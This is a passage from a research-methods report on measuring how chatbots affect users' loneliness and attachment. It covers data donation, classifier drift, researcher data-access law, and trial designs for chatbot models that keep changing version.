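Researchers without access to company logs can ask users to share their own chat histories, usually for payment. This method is called data donation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) recruited 36 undergraduates through flyers on a US campus and paid them $10 each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who used their right under European privacy law to get a copy of their data.

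Many people who could donate their chat history don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a study on the recruitment site Prolific in which 767 of 2,884 regular ChatGPT users (27%) finished and donated their history. A follow-up that summer obtained histories from 425, or 15% of the original 2,884. The users who remained were, in the paper's words, "multiply selected".

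The Character.AI donations give the best idea of how donors differ from non-donors, because the researchers surveyed both groups. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), participants could install a browser extension that exported their chats and let them remove sensitive passages. People who had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them or were single were more likely to donate, while people with higher wellbeing or more intense use were less likely to. An estimate of how much the average Character.AI user discloses would probably be too high if it were based on these chats.

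The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which first estimates what makes people donate, then uses the result to adjust the main analysis, including for unmeasured traits that affect both donation and the outcome. The method works best with a factor that affects willingness to donate but has no other link to wellbeing, such as a randomly varied payment. The researchers used demographic and usage measures instead. Some of these, such as being single or confiding in a chatbot, may well have their own link to wellbeing, so the correction depends heavily on statistical assumptions. It also can't restore passages that donors removed, which were probably among the most intimate.

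WildChat, the best-known public collection, was built by offering people free use of a chatbot if they agreed to the anonymous collection of their conversations. The release of 4.8 million conversations covers April 2023 to July 2025 and records the model and time for each one, so they are easy to sort by version. But the collection contains little that resembles a relationship. People who want a companion have little reason to look for one in a research interface that publishes the transcripts. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports an average of 1.7 turns per conversation in WildChat, 2.6 for a group of 300 WildChat power users, and 6.0 for its own donors. The donors' conversations also lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.2 in WildChat, presumably because donors often returned to an old conversation.

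The source of the data can affect a result. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified most of the 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat as work-related, while OpenAI puts work at about 30% of consumer use worldwide. Ma and colleagues present the high share of work as a feature of the Australian data, but it may have more to do with WildChat than with Australia, and they also counted academic tasks as work. Comparing Australians with other WildChat users would be a fairer test of whether Australians differ.

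Donated histories are most useful for following the same people over several years. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. Their paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, has the same title as the OpenAI study. The donors came from Clickworker, a site for small online jobs, and two thirds were men. Their 202,590 conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026.

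Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term ChatGPT users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of the users. New users can't explain the increase, because the comparison follows the same people. But the sample leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up, since users needed at least 30 conversations over at least a year to be included.

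The cause is less clear because users gained experience while the models changed, with histories spanning GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. With many donors who started using the models at different times, researchers could compare new and experienced users of the same version, although early and late adopters may differ in other ways.

One of the researchers also read 400 of the expressive conversations in full and found that hardly any consisted only of emotional expression. For instance, one user in India described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A classifier that must label such a conversation as either emotional or a request for advice will miss part of it.

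### When the classifier changes too

In all of the large studies above, a language model labelled the conversations, so researchers may be using one changing AI to measure another. OpenAI has already followed its first 25 emotional classifiers with a second set of 53. Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify emotional conversations in 2025, and a team that repeated the study with a newer Claude might get different results from the same transcripts.

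Small errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Let $s$ be the true share of emotional conversations, $c$ the proportion of them that the classifier catches, and $f$ the proportion of other conversations that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is

$$q = sc + (1-s)f$$

Suppose 2% of conversations are emotional, and a classifier catches 85% of them but also wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest. The reported share of emotional conversations is then 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.012 = 2.9%. If the company switches the next year to a classifier that still catches 85% but wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest, the reported share rises to 3.9%. Emotional use appears to have grown by a third, even though people's behavior hasn't changed.

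The first remedy is a fixed set of conversations that people have labelled by hand. Researchers run every new classifier on this set before using it, which gives them $c$ and $f$, and they can then solve for the true share:

$$s = \frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

In the example, both years give 2%. But the set has to be much larger than usual. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with human ones on 100 conversations and found 84.3% agreement on the type of conversation. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post critical of the OpenAI study, says the study's classifiers were checked on 149 WildChat conversations and that the human raters often disagreed. If 1.9% of those conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, that would be about three. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1.2% to within 0.3 percentage points, researchers would need about 5,000 conversations without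 emotional content.

An easier check is to have people read a few hundred of the flagged conversations each year. In the example, 59% of the flags would be correct in the first year and 44% in the second, and a sample of this size would be enough to detect the difference. Reading only flagged conversations would not show how many emotional conversations the classifier missed, so researchers should also read some that it did not flag.

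The second remedy is to freeze the classifier. As with a frozen chatbot, the safest option is an open-weight model with a fixed prompt and settings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella got much of the benefit by using GPT-5-mini with the same instructions on all three years of conversations. But a frozen classifier can still become less accurate as people's language changes, so researchers need to add new conversations to the hand-labelled set every year and keep the old ones.

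Changes in the chatbot can also affect the labels. GPT-5-mini labelled each user message using up to five earlier turns as context, so if ChatGPT's replies became warmer, it might label the same user message as more emotional. Some of OpenAI's classifiers label the chatbot's own messages, so an update that added pet names would raise the rate of emotional conversations even if users' messages stayed the same. Researchers should report labels for users and chatbots separately. They could also label a sample of user messages with the chatbot's replies removed, to see whether the trend remains.

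Finally, when researchers adopt a better classifier, they should relabel the old conversations with it so that the whole period is measured the same way. This means keeping the conversations, which conflicts with privacy. OpenAI's study of emotional use kept the labels but not the text, so nobody can relabel the conversations from the study's own files. A reasonable compromise would be to ask a few thousand users for permission to store their conversations securely for several years. Whenever the classifier changed, the company could run the old and new versions on this sample and use the difference to adjust the longer record.

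## Agreements and laws that give researchers access

To find out how the arrival of GPT-5.5 Instant affected people like Nora, a researcher needs OpenAI's record of who received it and when, and a way to link that record to what those people wrote or how they felt. Researchers can get at least part of this in four main ways.

| Route | Who controls it | What researchers can get |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The company, which picks its partners | Potentially everything, including the power to assign versions |
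| Company research programme | The company, which sets the entry rules | Usually free use of the API, without user data |
| Legal access | A regulator, so far mainly in the EU | Non-public data, if an application succeeds |
| Export | Each user | That person's own chats |

Partnerships with AI companies give researchers the most access. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, OpenAI set up the participants' accounts, which no outsider could have done. But the Center for Humane Technology describes such partnerships as one-off, time-limited and open only to researchers with contacts inside the company. Researchers also have to trust that the company has given them complete data, and those who hope to work with it again may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

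Companies can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily. X ended its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Research programmes are easier to enter but offer less. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside researchers API credits, which help pay for tests of a model but provide no information about its users.

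Data exports depend less on a company's goodwill than other forms of access do. European privacy law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so OpenAI cannot refuse a request because it dislikes the study the user plans to join. But exports, like other donated chats, come from self-selected users and don't include the chatbot's filters or standing instructions.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

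The closest precedent for a large partnership is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose the other outside researchers. Meta, then called Facebook, paid the research costs but did not pay the academics. The teams registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, and only users who had consented took part in the experiments. Meta's employees handled the raw data, while the academics worked with versions that did not identify anyone. The lead academic authors had final control over the papers' content, and Meta could not block a paper because it disliked the findings.

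Michael Wagner, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. In "Independence by permission", published in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research to be rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for later collaborations. Meta had set the limits of the academics' independence. Its staff also knew what data the company held, whereas the academics could only ask for data they knew about.

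One of the experiments was later disputed. For three months from late September 2020, it replaced some users' algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. This changed what people saw but had no significant effect on their political polarisation. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, partway through the experiment. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by roughly a quarter while the measures were in force. The comparison group, which kept the algorithmic feed, therefore had Facebook's usual algorithm for only part of the study.

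Meta said it had announced emergency measures publicly at the time. The researchers stood by their experiment, which had compared the two feeds as they were in those months. Both points can be right, but neither shows what the usual algorithm does. Suppose untrustworthy sources make up 6% of a newest-first feed, 5% of the usual algorithmic feed and 4% of the emergency one. The experiment would measure a 2-point gap between the feeds, although the gap in an ordinary month is 1 point.

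The treatment-version problem also arose in this study, even though it had far more company cooperation than any chatbot study has had. The agreement protected the academics' right to publish, but it did not produce a public, dated record of the feed that readers could compare with the results.

### Whether EU law reaches a chatbot

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The additional duties that come with the status apply from January 2027. No companion chatbot had this status when ChatGPT received it, so for now the law offers no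 direct route to Replika's or Character.AI's records.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission based it on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month, but most of what Nora types in the evening involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they also point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) adds that the Commission can investigate related systems where applicable. Until the Commission or a court decides, OpenAI could argue that a search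 engine's duties don't extend to private conversations about a user's loneliness.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask the company for data that is publicly accessible on its service. This is useful for studying Reddit posts but of little use for private chats. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request non-public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives exposure logs and moderation records as examples. The research must help explain "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what the company does about them. These risks include harm to users' mental well-being, so a study of emotional dependence could plausibly qualify, as could a test of whether moving distressed users to a different model helps them.

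Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. They can be based outside the EU. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on applications. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

The record so far is poor. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that nobody had yet obtained data. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the first eight applications by the end of 2025.

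One team applied for TikTok data on the day applications opened and was refused about 80 working days later. The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's vetted-researcher status and data security, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Two team members had already taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the refusal.

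Accounts from September 2026 disagree about whether anyone has received vetted access yet. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study Google's AI summaries. Twelve days later, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference that regulators had not approved any requests for vetted access, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data. Either way, a team that applies for ChatGPT data in January 2027 should not plan on having it by the summer.

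Researchers whose application succeeds may still get less data than they need. The Act does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer aggregated, anonymised and predefined sets. A table of average message counts per country, for example, would not show whether the same people became more attached after an update. Under the detailed rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a company can suggest conditions for access, but the regulator does not have to accept them.

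During the drafting of those rules, researchers also asked for records of the experiments companies run on their own users. These could be the most valuable data, because a company that tests two AI personalities on randomly chosen users has made a comparison that outsiders cannot make. But Article 40 gives access only to data a company has, so researchers cannot use it to decide who gets an update or to ask users how lonely they are.

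### What US states require

American lawmakers have been more active on chatbots, but they have mostly asked for reports. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states this year, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Most of the bills include reminders that the chatbot is not human, procedures for users in crisis, extra protection for minors and regular reports to the state. None of these measures gives researchers access to conversations or version records.

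In California, companies that run companion chatbots must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The reports will include how many times the companies referred users to crisis services, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The reports must not contain identifying information, and the office will publish data from them. Oregon will require annual filings from January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

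Such counts are hard to interpret when the chatbot changes. If a company reports 10,000 crisis referrals one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, it may have twice as many users, or it may have installed a more sensitive filter. The reports would be much more useful if they also gave the number of users and the dates of any filter changes.

Virginia considered two bills in 2026 and passed neither. One would have required companies to publish safety test results, an anonymised catalogue of incidents and quarterly figures. The other would have required them to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. JCOTS recommends trying again, partly to close the "information asymmetry" between companies and everyone else. The options it proposes are mainly risk assessments and reports filed with state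 agencies. Agencies may learn a good deal from these, but independent researchers would still have to rely on companies' summaries of their own data.

In Congress, the proposed SAFE BOTs Act would direct the health secretary to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. Four years would span many versions of every major chatbot, so the study would need a version log from its first day. JCOTS's summary of the bill doesn't mention any requirement that companies supply one. The bill would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters.

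### When the terms of service restrict testing

A chatbot's terms of service may restrict researchers who test it themselves instead of using company data. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, a restriction that could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

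A company has enforced such a clause at least once, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025. Press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. The dispute was between rivals, so it is weak evidence that a psychologist who sends Claude a monthly set of emotional messages would lose access. A team that trained an open-weight companion to imitate ChatGPT for a long trial would have more reason to worry, because the result might count as a competing product. Even a small risk can matter to a university's lawyers, and losing an account in month seven would leave a permanent gap in a year of tests.

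Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect outsiders who test a chatbot in good faith for academic research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period. They should give this notice after collecting their data, because a company that knew which accounts were testing its chatbot could treat them differently. A safe harbour would make the monthly tests of a registered cohort much safer to plan, but it would not give researchers access to user data.

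### Three models from health research

Medical researchers have long needed sensitive records they do not own. The Center for Humane Technology points to three ways they get them.

| Model | Where the data sit | How access works |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | With an independent body that recruited half a million volunteers | Approved researchers from any country can study them |
| Sentinel, run by the US drug regulator, the FDA | With the hospitals and insurers that already hold them | Queries travel to the data, and only answers come back |
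| European Genome-phenome Archive | In an archive of data from thousands of studies | Researchers get a dataset if they meet its consent terms |

UK Biobank could be a model for studying chatbot users who are willing to be followed for years. An independent body could recruit them, obtain their consent, collect their chats from the company and link the chats to regular questionnaires about loneliness. Researchers would still have the data if OpenAI changed its policy. But only about one in twenty of the people UK Biobank invited joined, and they were healthier than average. People who let a research body keep their conversations with an AI partner would probably be at least as unrepresentative.

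Sentinel avoids this because it uses the records of everyone the participating insurers and hospitals cover. In a similar system for chatbots, a researcher would write a program to count, for example, how many users doubled their late-night use in the month after an update. OpenAI would run the program on its own machines and return the totals. If Anthropic and Google stored their records in the same format, they could run the same program.

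But OpenAI would be answering questions about its own product. The hospitals and insurers in Sentinel did not make the drugs that the FDA is checking, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. A query system for chatbots therefore needs an outside check that the answers are complete, more than Sentinel does.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose one query returns 41 users in a town whose chats show signs of severe distress, and a second query that leaves out women over 80 returns 40. Anyone who knows the town's only female ChatGPT user over 80 can then infer that her chats show those signs. The usual protections are to refuse queries about very small groups, add a little random noise to the results and keep a record of every query.

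The genome archive's approach suits research that needs more than totals, such as a study of how a conversation turned from homework to suicide. A committee could approve each project and hold it to what the users had agreed to. A user might, for instance, allow research on loneliness but not the training of new models. Reviewing every project is slow, but few teams need to read transcripts.

### Terms for an agreement

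Most of what went wrong in earlier partnerships could have been addressed in writing at the start. An agreement between a chatbot company and outside researchers would need at least these terms:

1. The company keeps a version log for every participant, with the date and time at which each model, system prompt, filter, memory system and routing rule took effect for that person.
2. It tells the researchers about planned updates at least two weeks ahead and about emergency changes within two days. They keep this confidential until the release.
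3. It provides individual-level records under pseudonyms that stay the same over time or, if the records can't leave the company, runs the researchers' own code on them and allows an outside audit.
4. It may comment on a draft for 30 days and ask for the removal of personal data or security details. An independent arbiter settles disagreements, and the company cannot veto or delay publication for any other reason.
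5. The money comes from public or charitable funders, or from a pool that several companies pay into and an independent body distributes.
6. Users choose whether to take part and can withdraw later. The researchers then delete their records, though not results already published.
7. The researchers protect other people who appear in the chats, do not try to identify them and do not quote passages that could expose them.

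For the second term, Abraham and Bucknall offer a usable definition of an update. They propose "component triggers", which would require a company to log and disclose, within a fixed time, any change to the parts around the model, such as the system prompt or routing. This avoids arguments about whether a change was important enough to disclose, and it would have covered January's new personality instructions.

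The audit in the third term could use exports. Researchers would ask some users for their own copies of their chats and check, without telling the company whose they had, whether the same conversations appeared in its dataset. If the company had left out 1% of conversations at random, the chance that a check of 300 would miss every gap is

$$0.99^{300} = 0.049$$

or about 5%. The check would be less reliable if the gaps were concentrated among people who never donate, so the auditors should also be able to inspect the code that selects the records.

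Deletion makes results harder to reproduce, because a second team will analyse a slightly smaller dataset than the first. The researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many people have withdrawn since publication and rerunning the main analysis without them.

The seventh term is the hardest to meet. Nora can agree to share what she wrote about her sister's drinking, but her sister hasn't agreed. Removing names helps, but a phrase like "my sister, the only vet in the village" still identifies someone. A reasonable rule would be for software to label such passages inside the company and for researchers to receive only the labels. People could read the original text only when a project can't be done without it.

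### The companies' objections

Companies have good reasons for some of their caution. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a leak could end marriages or careers. Facebook's experience shows the risk of giving researchers access. An academic's personality app collected data on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never used it, and the data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Companies also fear that sharing details of their safety filters would help people get around the filters, and that sharing their system prompts and weights would help competitors.

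Platforms also raised the privacy objection against Article 40, arguing that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data. Bruns reports that Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data to customers. That shows some inconsistency, but it does not make intimate chats safe to share. The health models answer the objection better, because they handle records of disease, drug use and DNA, which are about as sensitive as a conversation with a chatbot, by controlling who can see what. The privacy objection is therefore strong against giving complete transcripts to any university that asks, weaker against approved projects with consenting users, and weakest against queries that return only totals for large groups.

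Security and trade secrets justify withholding how a filter or prompt works, but not when it changed. A company could give researchers a hash of each configuration, as Replicate does for its models, which would show when something changed without revealing the system prompt. The hash would have to leave out users' personal memories, or each user would have a different hash.

The remaining obstacle is commercial. If one company opens its records and its rivals don't, it may be the only one to face headlines about lonely users. The Center for Humane Technology suspects that this risk holds some companies back. A rule covering every large chatbot would remove the disadvantage. Lawmakers could start with the version log for standard settings, which can be published without sharing anyone's conversations.

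## Designs that combine fixed and changing versions

A version log would show which version each participant received, but would not settle whether everyone should have received the same one. Some researchers want to hold the model fixed so that they know what caused a result. Others want to study the product as it evolves, because that is how people experience it.

### What each side wants to measure

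The warmth trial by Kirk and colleagues makes the best case for a fixed model. Each of its five versions of Llama had about 400 users and kept the same warmth for four weeks, so the researchers could find that attachment peaked at moderate warmth. If an update in week two had made every version a little warmer, the groups would still have differed, but the researchers could not have told at which level of warmth attachment peaked.

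Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015), in *Trials of Intervention Principles*, make the best case against fixing the version, though they were writing about health apps. Locking an app down for a trial also locks in its defects, and the app may be out of date by the time the results appear. A large trial is worth its cost if the treatment will stay in use for years, but a given release of an app won't. According to the paper, researchers who discover a fault halfway through can keep testing an app they know is faulty, change it without saying so, or report the change and face the question of what they have tested.

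The argument is stronger for chatbots. Nora never spent a year with one model, and neither did anyone else who used ChatGPT's default. Updates themselves may also affect people, as Replika's removal of erotic role-play seems to have done, and a trial with a frozen model excludes them.

Much of the dispute disappears once each side states its estimand. Suppose a study lasts two months and the company replaces version A with version B after the first. Write $Y(A,B)$ for a person's loneliness at the end if they had A and then B, $Y(A,A)$ if they had A throughout, and $Y(0,0)$ if they had no chatbot. The two sides want to know

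$$\text{fixed} = E[Y(A,A)] - E[Y(0,0)]$$

$$\text{evolving} = E[Y(A,B)] - E[Y(0,0)]$$

A company deciding how warm to make its next model needs to know the effect of a fixed version. A parent deciding whether a teenager should sign up is closer to needing the effect of a changing series of versions, although the study can only describe last year's series and the teenager will use next year's.

### One trial that measures both

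A single trial can estimate both quantities. Suppose researchers have two versions of a chatbot, old and new, and can keep each one unchanged. They randomly assign people to four groups for eight weeks. Everyone rates how attached they feel to AI in general, so that people without a chatbot can answer the same questions. In this invented example, all the groups start at an average score of 50 out of 100.

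| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Attachment at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | None | None | 50 |
| Old version | Old | Old | 54 |
| New version | New | New | 52 |
| Switched | Old | New | 49 |

Eight weeks of the old version raise attachment by 54 − 50 = 4 points, and eight weeks of the new one raise it by 52 − 50 = 2.

To find the effect of switching, the researchers need to know where the switched group would have ended up if the change itself had made no difference. If weekly effects add up, each week with the old version adds half a point and each week with the new one adds a quarter. Four weeks of each would give

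$$50 + 4 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 53$$

which is the midpoint between 54 and 52. The switched group scored 49, so switching cost 49 − 53 = −4 points. "Cost" here means only lost attachment, and some people may be better off less attached.

Researchers who tested either version alone would report that the chatbot makes people more attached, while those who followed the changing product would compare 49 with 50 and report that it makes them slightly less attached. Both reports would be correct, but neither would show that the switch reduced attachment by as much as eight weeks of the old version had increased it.

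The figure of −4 assumes that each week with a version adds the same amount, regardless of when it falls or what came before. That may well be false, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness about the end of the week's chats rose mainly in the last week. If both versions had their whole effect in the first four weeks, the switched group should have reached 54, and the shortfall would be 5 points. If the whole effect came in the last four weeks, the group should have reached 52, and the shortfall would be 3. A survey at week four would show which is closer to the truth.

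Adding a fifth group that starts with the new version and switches to the old one helps more. Between them, the two switched groups use each version in both the first and second halves of the eight weeks. If switching has no effect, their final average should therefore be 53, however the gains are spread over that time. If the new-to-old group ends at 51, the two groups average 50, so switching lowers the average across the two directions by 3 points.

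The fifth group also tests whether the order of the versions matters. If the week-four survey confirms that gains were steady, switching from old to new left scores 4 points lower than they would otherwise have been, and switching from new to old left them 2 points lower. That would mean losing the old version was worse than losing the new one. If both switches had the same effect, people would seem to mind the disruption itself, whichever version they lost. People sometimes move back to an old version, as paying users did when OpenAI restored GPT-4o.

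### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two groups, the usual rule of thumb for the number of people in each is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 16 comes from $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 = 15.7$. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

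If attachment scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the old version's effect of 4 points is a $d$ of 0.2, which takes 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per group to detect. The new version's effect of 2 points is a $d$ of 0.1 and takes 1,600 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. These counts include only people who finish the study. If a fifth drop out, as happened in the deactivation experiment, the researchers must start with 500 or 2,000 per group, so the four-group trial could need 8,000 people.

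The loss from switching is the difference between the switched group and the average of two other groups. That average is less noisy than a single group's result, so measuring the loss takes fewer people per group than measuring an equally large difference between two groups. The 16 in the sample-size formula becomes about 12, so detecting a loss of 4 points takes 300 people per group.

Researchers can also reduce the sample by measuring people more than once. Much of the variation in a final loneliness score exists because some people were lonelier from the start, and a baseline score lets the analysis remove that part. Further surveys at the end average out the effect of a bad day. If any two of a person's scores have a correlation of $r$, and the researchers take one baseline and $m$ final measurements, they need only this fraction of the original sample:

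$$\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m} - r^2$$

With a correlation of 0.7 between surveys, a baseline and one final survey reduce the required sample from 1,600 participants per group to about 820, and a baseline and three final surveys reduce it to about 500. The final surveys should be close together, for instance all in the last two weeks. Scores from before week five can't show the effect of the switch, and including early scores would dilute an effect that builds up slowly.

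Zhao and colleagues benefited from this approach by surveying just over 300 people per group up to five times. By a rough calculation from their p-value, their estimate for loneliness was about as precise as if they had surveyed three times as many people once, at the end. Even so, a trial with that precision has only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. A larger sample would not have fixed their uneven drop-out.

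### When new versions keep arriving

Four or five groups are enough to study one update, but a chatbot may be updated several times a year. Medical and health-app researchers have developed designs for treatments that keep changing. Some of these designs can handle slower outcomes than others.

| Design | What the researchers do | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of intervention principles | Let the product change within written limits | Slow or quick |
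| Platform trial | Add each new version as a new group | Any that appear while the version is still available, such as loneliness after eight weeks |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Move people to a new version on random dates | Quick ones, or slow ones if the steps are long |
| Micro-randomised trial | Randomise a small feature many times for each person | Only quick ones, such as mood after a chat |

#### Trials of intervention principles

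Mohr and colleagues propose testing the idea behind an app instead of a single release. Before the trial, the researchers write a principle statement of what the app helps people do, how, and for what purpose. They may then change anything the statement doesn't specify, as long as they record each change and the reason for it. Mohr and colleagues give the example of a trial of goal-setting, self-monitoring and feedback in MyFitnessPal, a weight-loss app. The developers could add a barcode scanner, because it only makes logging food easier. Adding a social network would make the result hard to interpret, because it would introduce a new motive, accountability to other people.

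A companion chatbot could also have a principle statement, such as that a chatbot reduces loneliness if it asks about the user's friends and encourages contact with them. The researchers could then replace the underlying model in month four if tests showed that the new one still did both. A principle about warmth would work much less well, because almost any new model changes how warm the chatbot sounds. The researchers also have to control the changes, which they can't do with ChatGPT because OpenAI decides when and how to update it.

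If the researchers simply pool everyone at the end, they get an average over versions. Mohr and colleagues suggest a "cumulative trial" instead, a series of smaller trials that each compare the current version with a control. In simplified form, their model of a person's outcome is

$$Y = \mu + Z \times \beta \times g_t \times u + \text{error}$$

$Z$ is 1 for people who get the app and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is the effect of the best possible version, fully used. $g_t$ measures how close version $t$ comes to the best, from 0 to 1, and $u$, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the person uses it. Since $g_t$ is never negative, every version must change the outcome in the same direction. The equation therefore can't describe a chatbot whose first version lowers loneliness and whose second raises it. Mohr and colleagues offer the equation only as an illustration, and chatbot researchers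 should let each version have its own effect, positive or negative.

#### Platform trials

A platform trial keeps a control group running while researchers add and drop treatments under one protocol. STAMPEDE, a British-led trial for men with advanced prostate cancer, began in 2005 with five experimental treatments and a control. *Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) reports that the trial stopped recruiting to two of the five in April 2011 and added another drug, abiraterone, that November. In a chatbot trial, researchers could add a group for each new snapshot and recruit to a group without a chatbot throughout.

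STAMPEDE compares a new treatment only with controls who joined while that treatment was open. Suppose that people without a chatbot average 40 on a loneliness scale in 2026 and 44 in 2027. A new version joins the trial in 2027, and its users average 42. Compared with the 2027 controls, the version lowers loneliness by 2 points. If the researchers pool equal numbers of controls from both years, the controls average 42 and the estimated effect is zero. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* lists changes in the patients, the usual care or the season as causes of this bias. In chatbot trials, the cause is the shifting baseline. Including the earlier controls would make the estimate more precise, but *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* (Lee and Wason, 2020) describes their use as controversial among statisticians.

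Platform trials work best when there are many treatments to test, recruitment is fast and a useful outcome appears fairly quickly, according to *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*. Chatbot companies release plenty of versions to test. Measuring loneliness after eight weeks is probably quick enough if researchers can recruit a whole group within a month or two of a version's release, but a year is too long because the company may retire the version first.

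#### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone eventually gets the new treatment, at a randomly assigned time. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend this design particularly when researchers expect a treatment to do more good than harm, or cannot deliver it to everyone at once. The simplest case is an update that a company releases to users after random delays. Most such trials switch whole hospitals or schools, and *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, a review, found that switching individuals is possible but uncommon. An app company could easily switch users individually.

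Slow outcomes are a problem for this design. Copas, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Designing a stepped wedge trial* (2015) that each step normally has to last longer than the treatment takes to affect the outcome. If a new version needs eight weeks to change how lonely people feel, a trial with four steps will take more than seven months. Nora's default model changed in May, August and October, so it would have changed again before the last group switched. Excluding measurements taken while an effect is still building can halve the step length, but the trial may then need more participants.

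The analysis also has to allow for changes over time, because people always get the new version after the old one. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, distinguish comparing the same people before and after the switch from comparing people who have switched with people still waiting in the same period. Only the second comparison gets the full benefit of randomisation.

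Copas and colleagues warn that the time people spend waiting can change how they respond to the new treatment. This is usually a problem in medicine, because patients may get sicker while they wait, but it could be one of the most useful features of the design for studying human-AI relationships. If everyone starts with the old version on the same day and switches on a random date, the time each person has to become attached before the change is also random. Researchers could then test whether losing a version hurts more after six months than after two.

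#### Micro-randomised trials

Micro-randomised trials are the most efficient of these designs, but they cannot measure loneliness well. *Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, explains the method with HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app has a 40% chance of sending a suggestion, so each person is randomised 210 times. The outcome is the number of steps the person takes in the next hour.

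Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*, define the effect at moment $t$ as

$$\beta(t) = E[Y_{t+1} \mid I_t=1, A_t=1] - E[Y_{t+1} \mid I_t=1, A_t=0]$$

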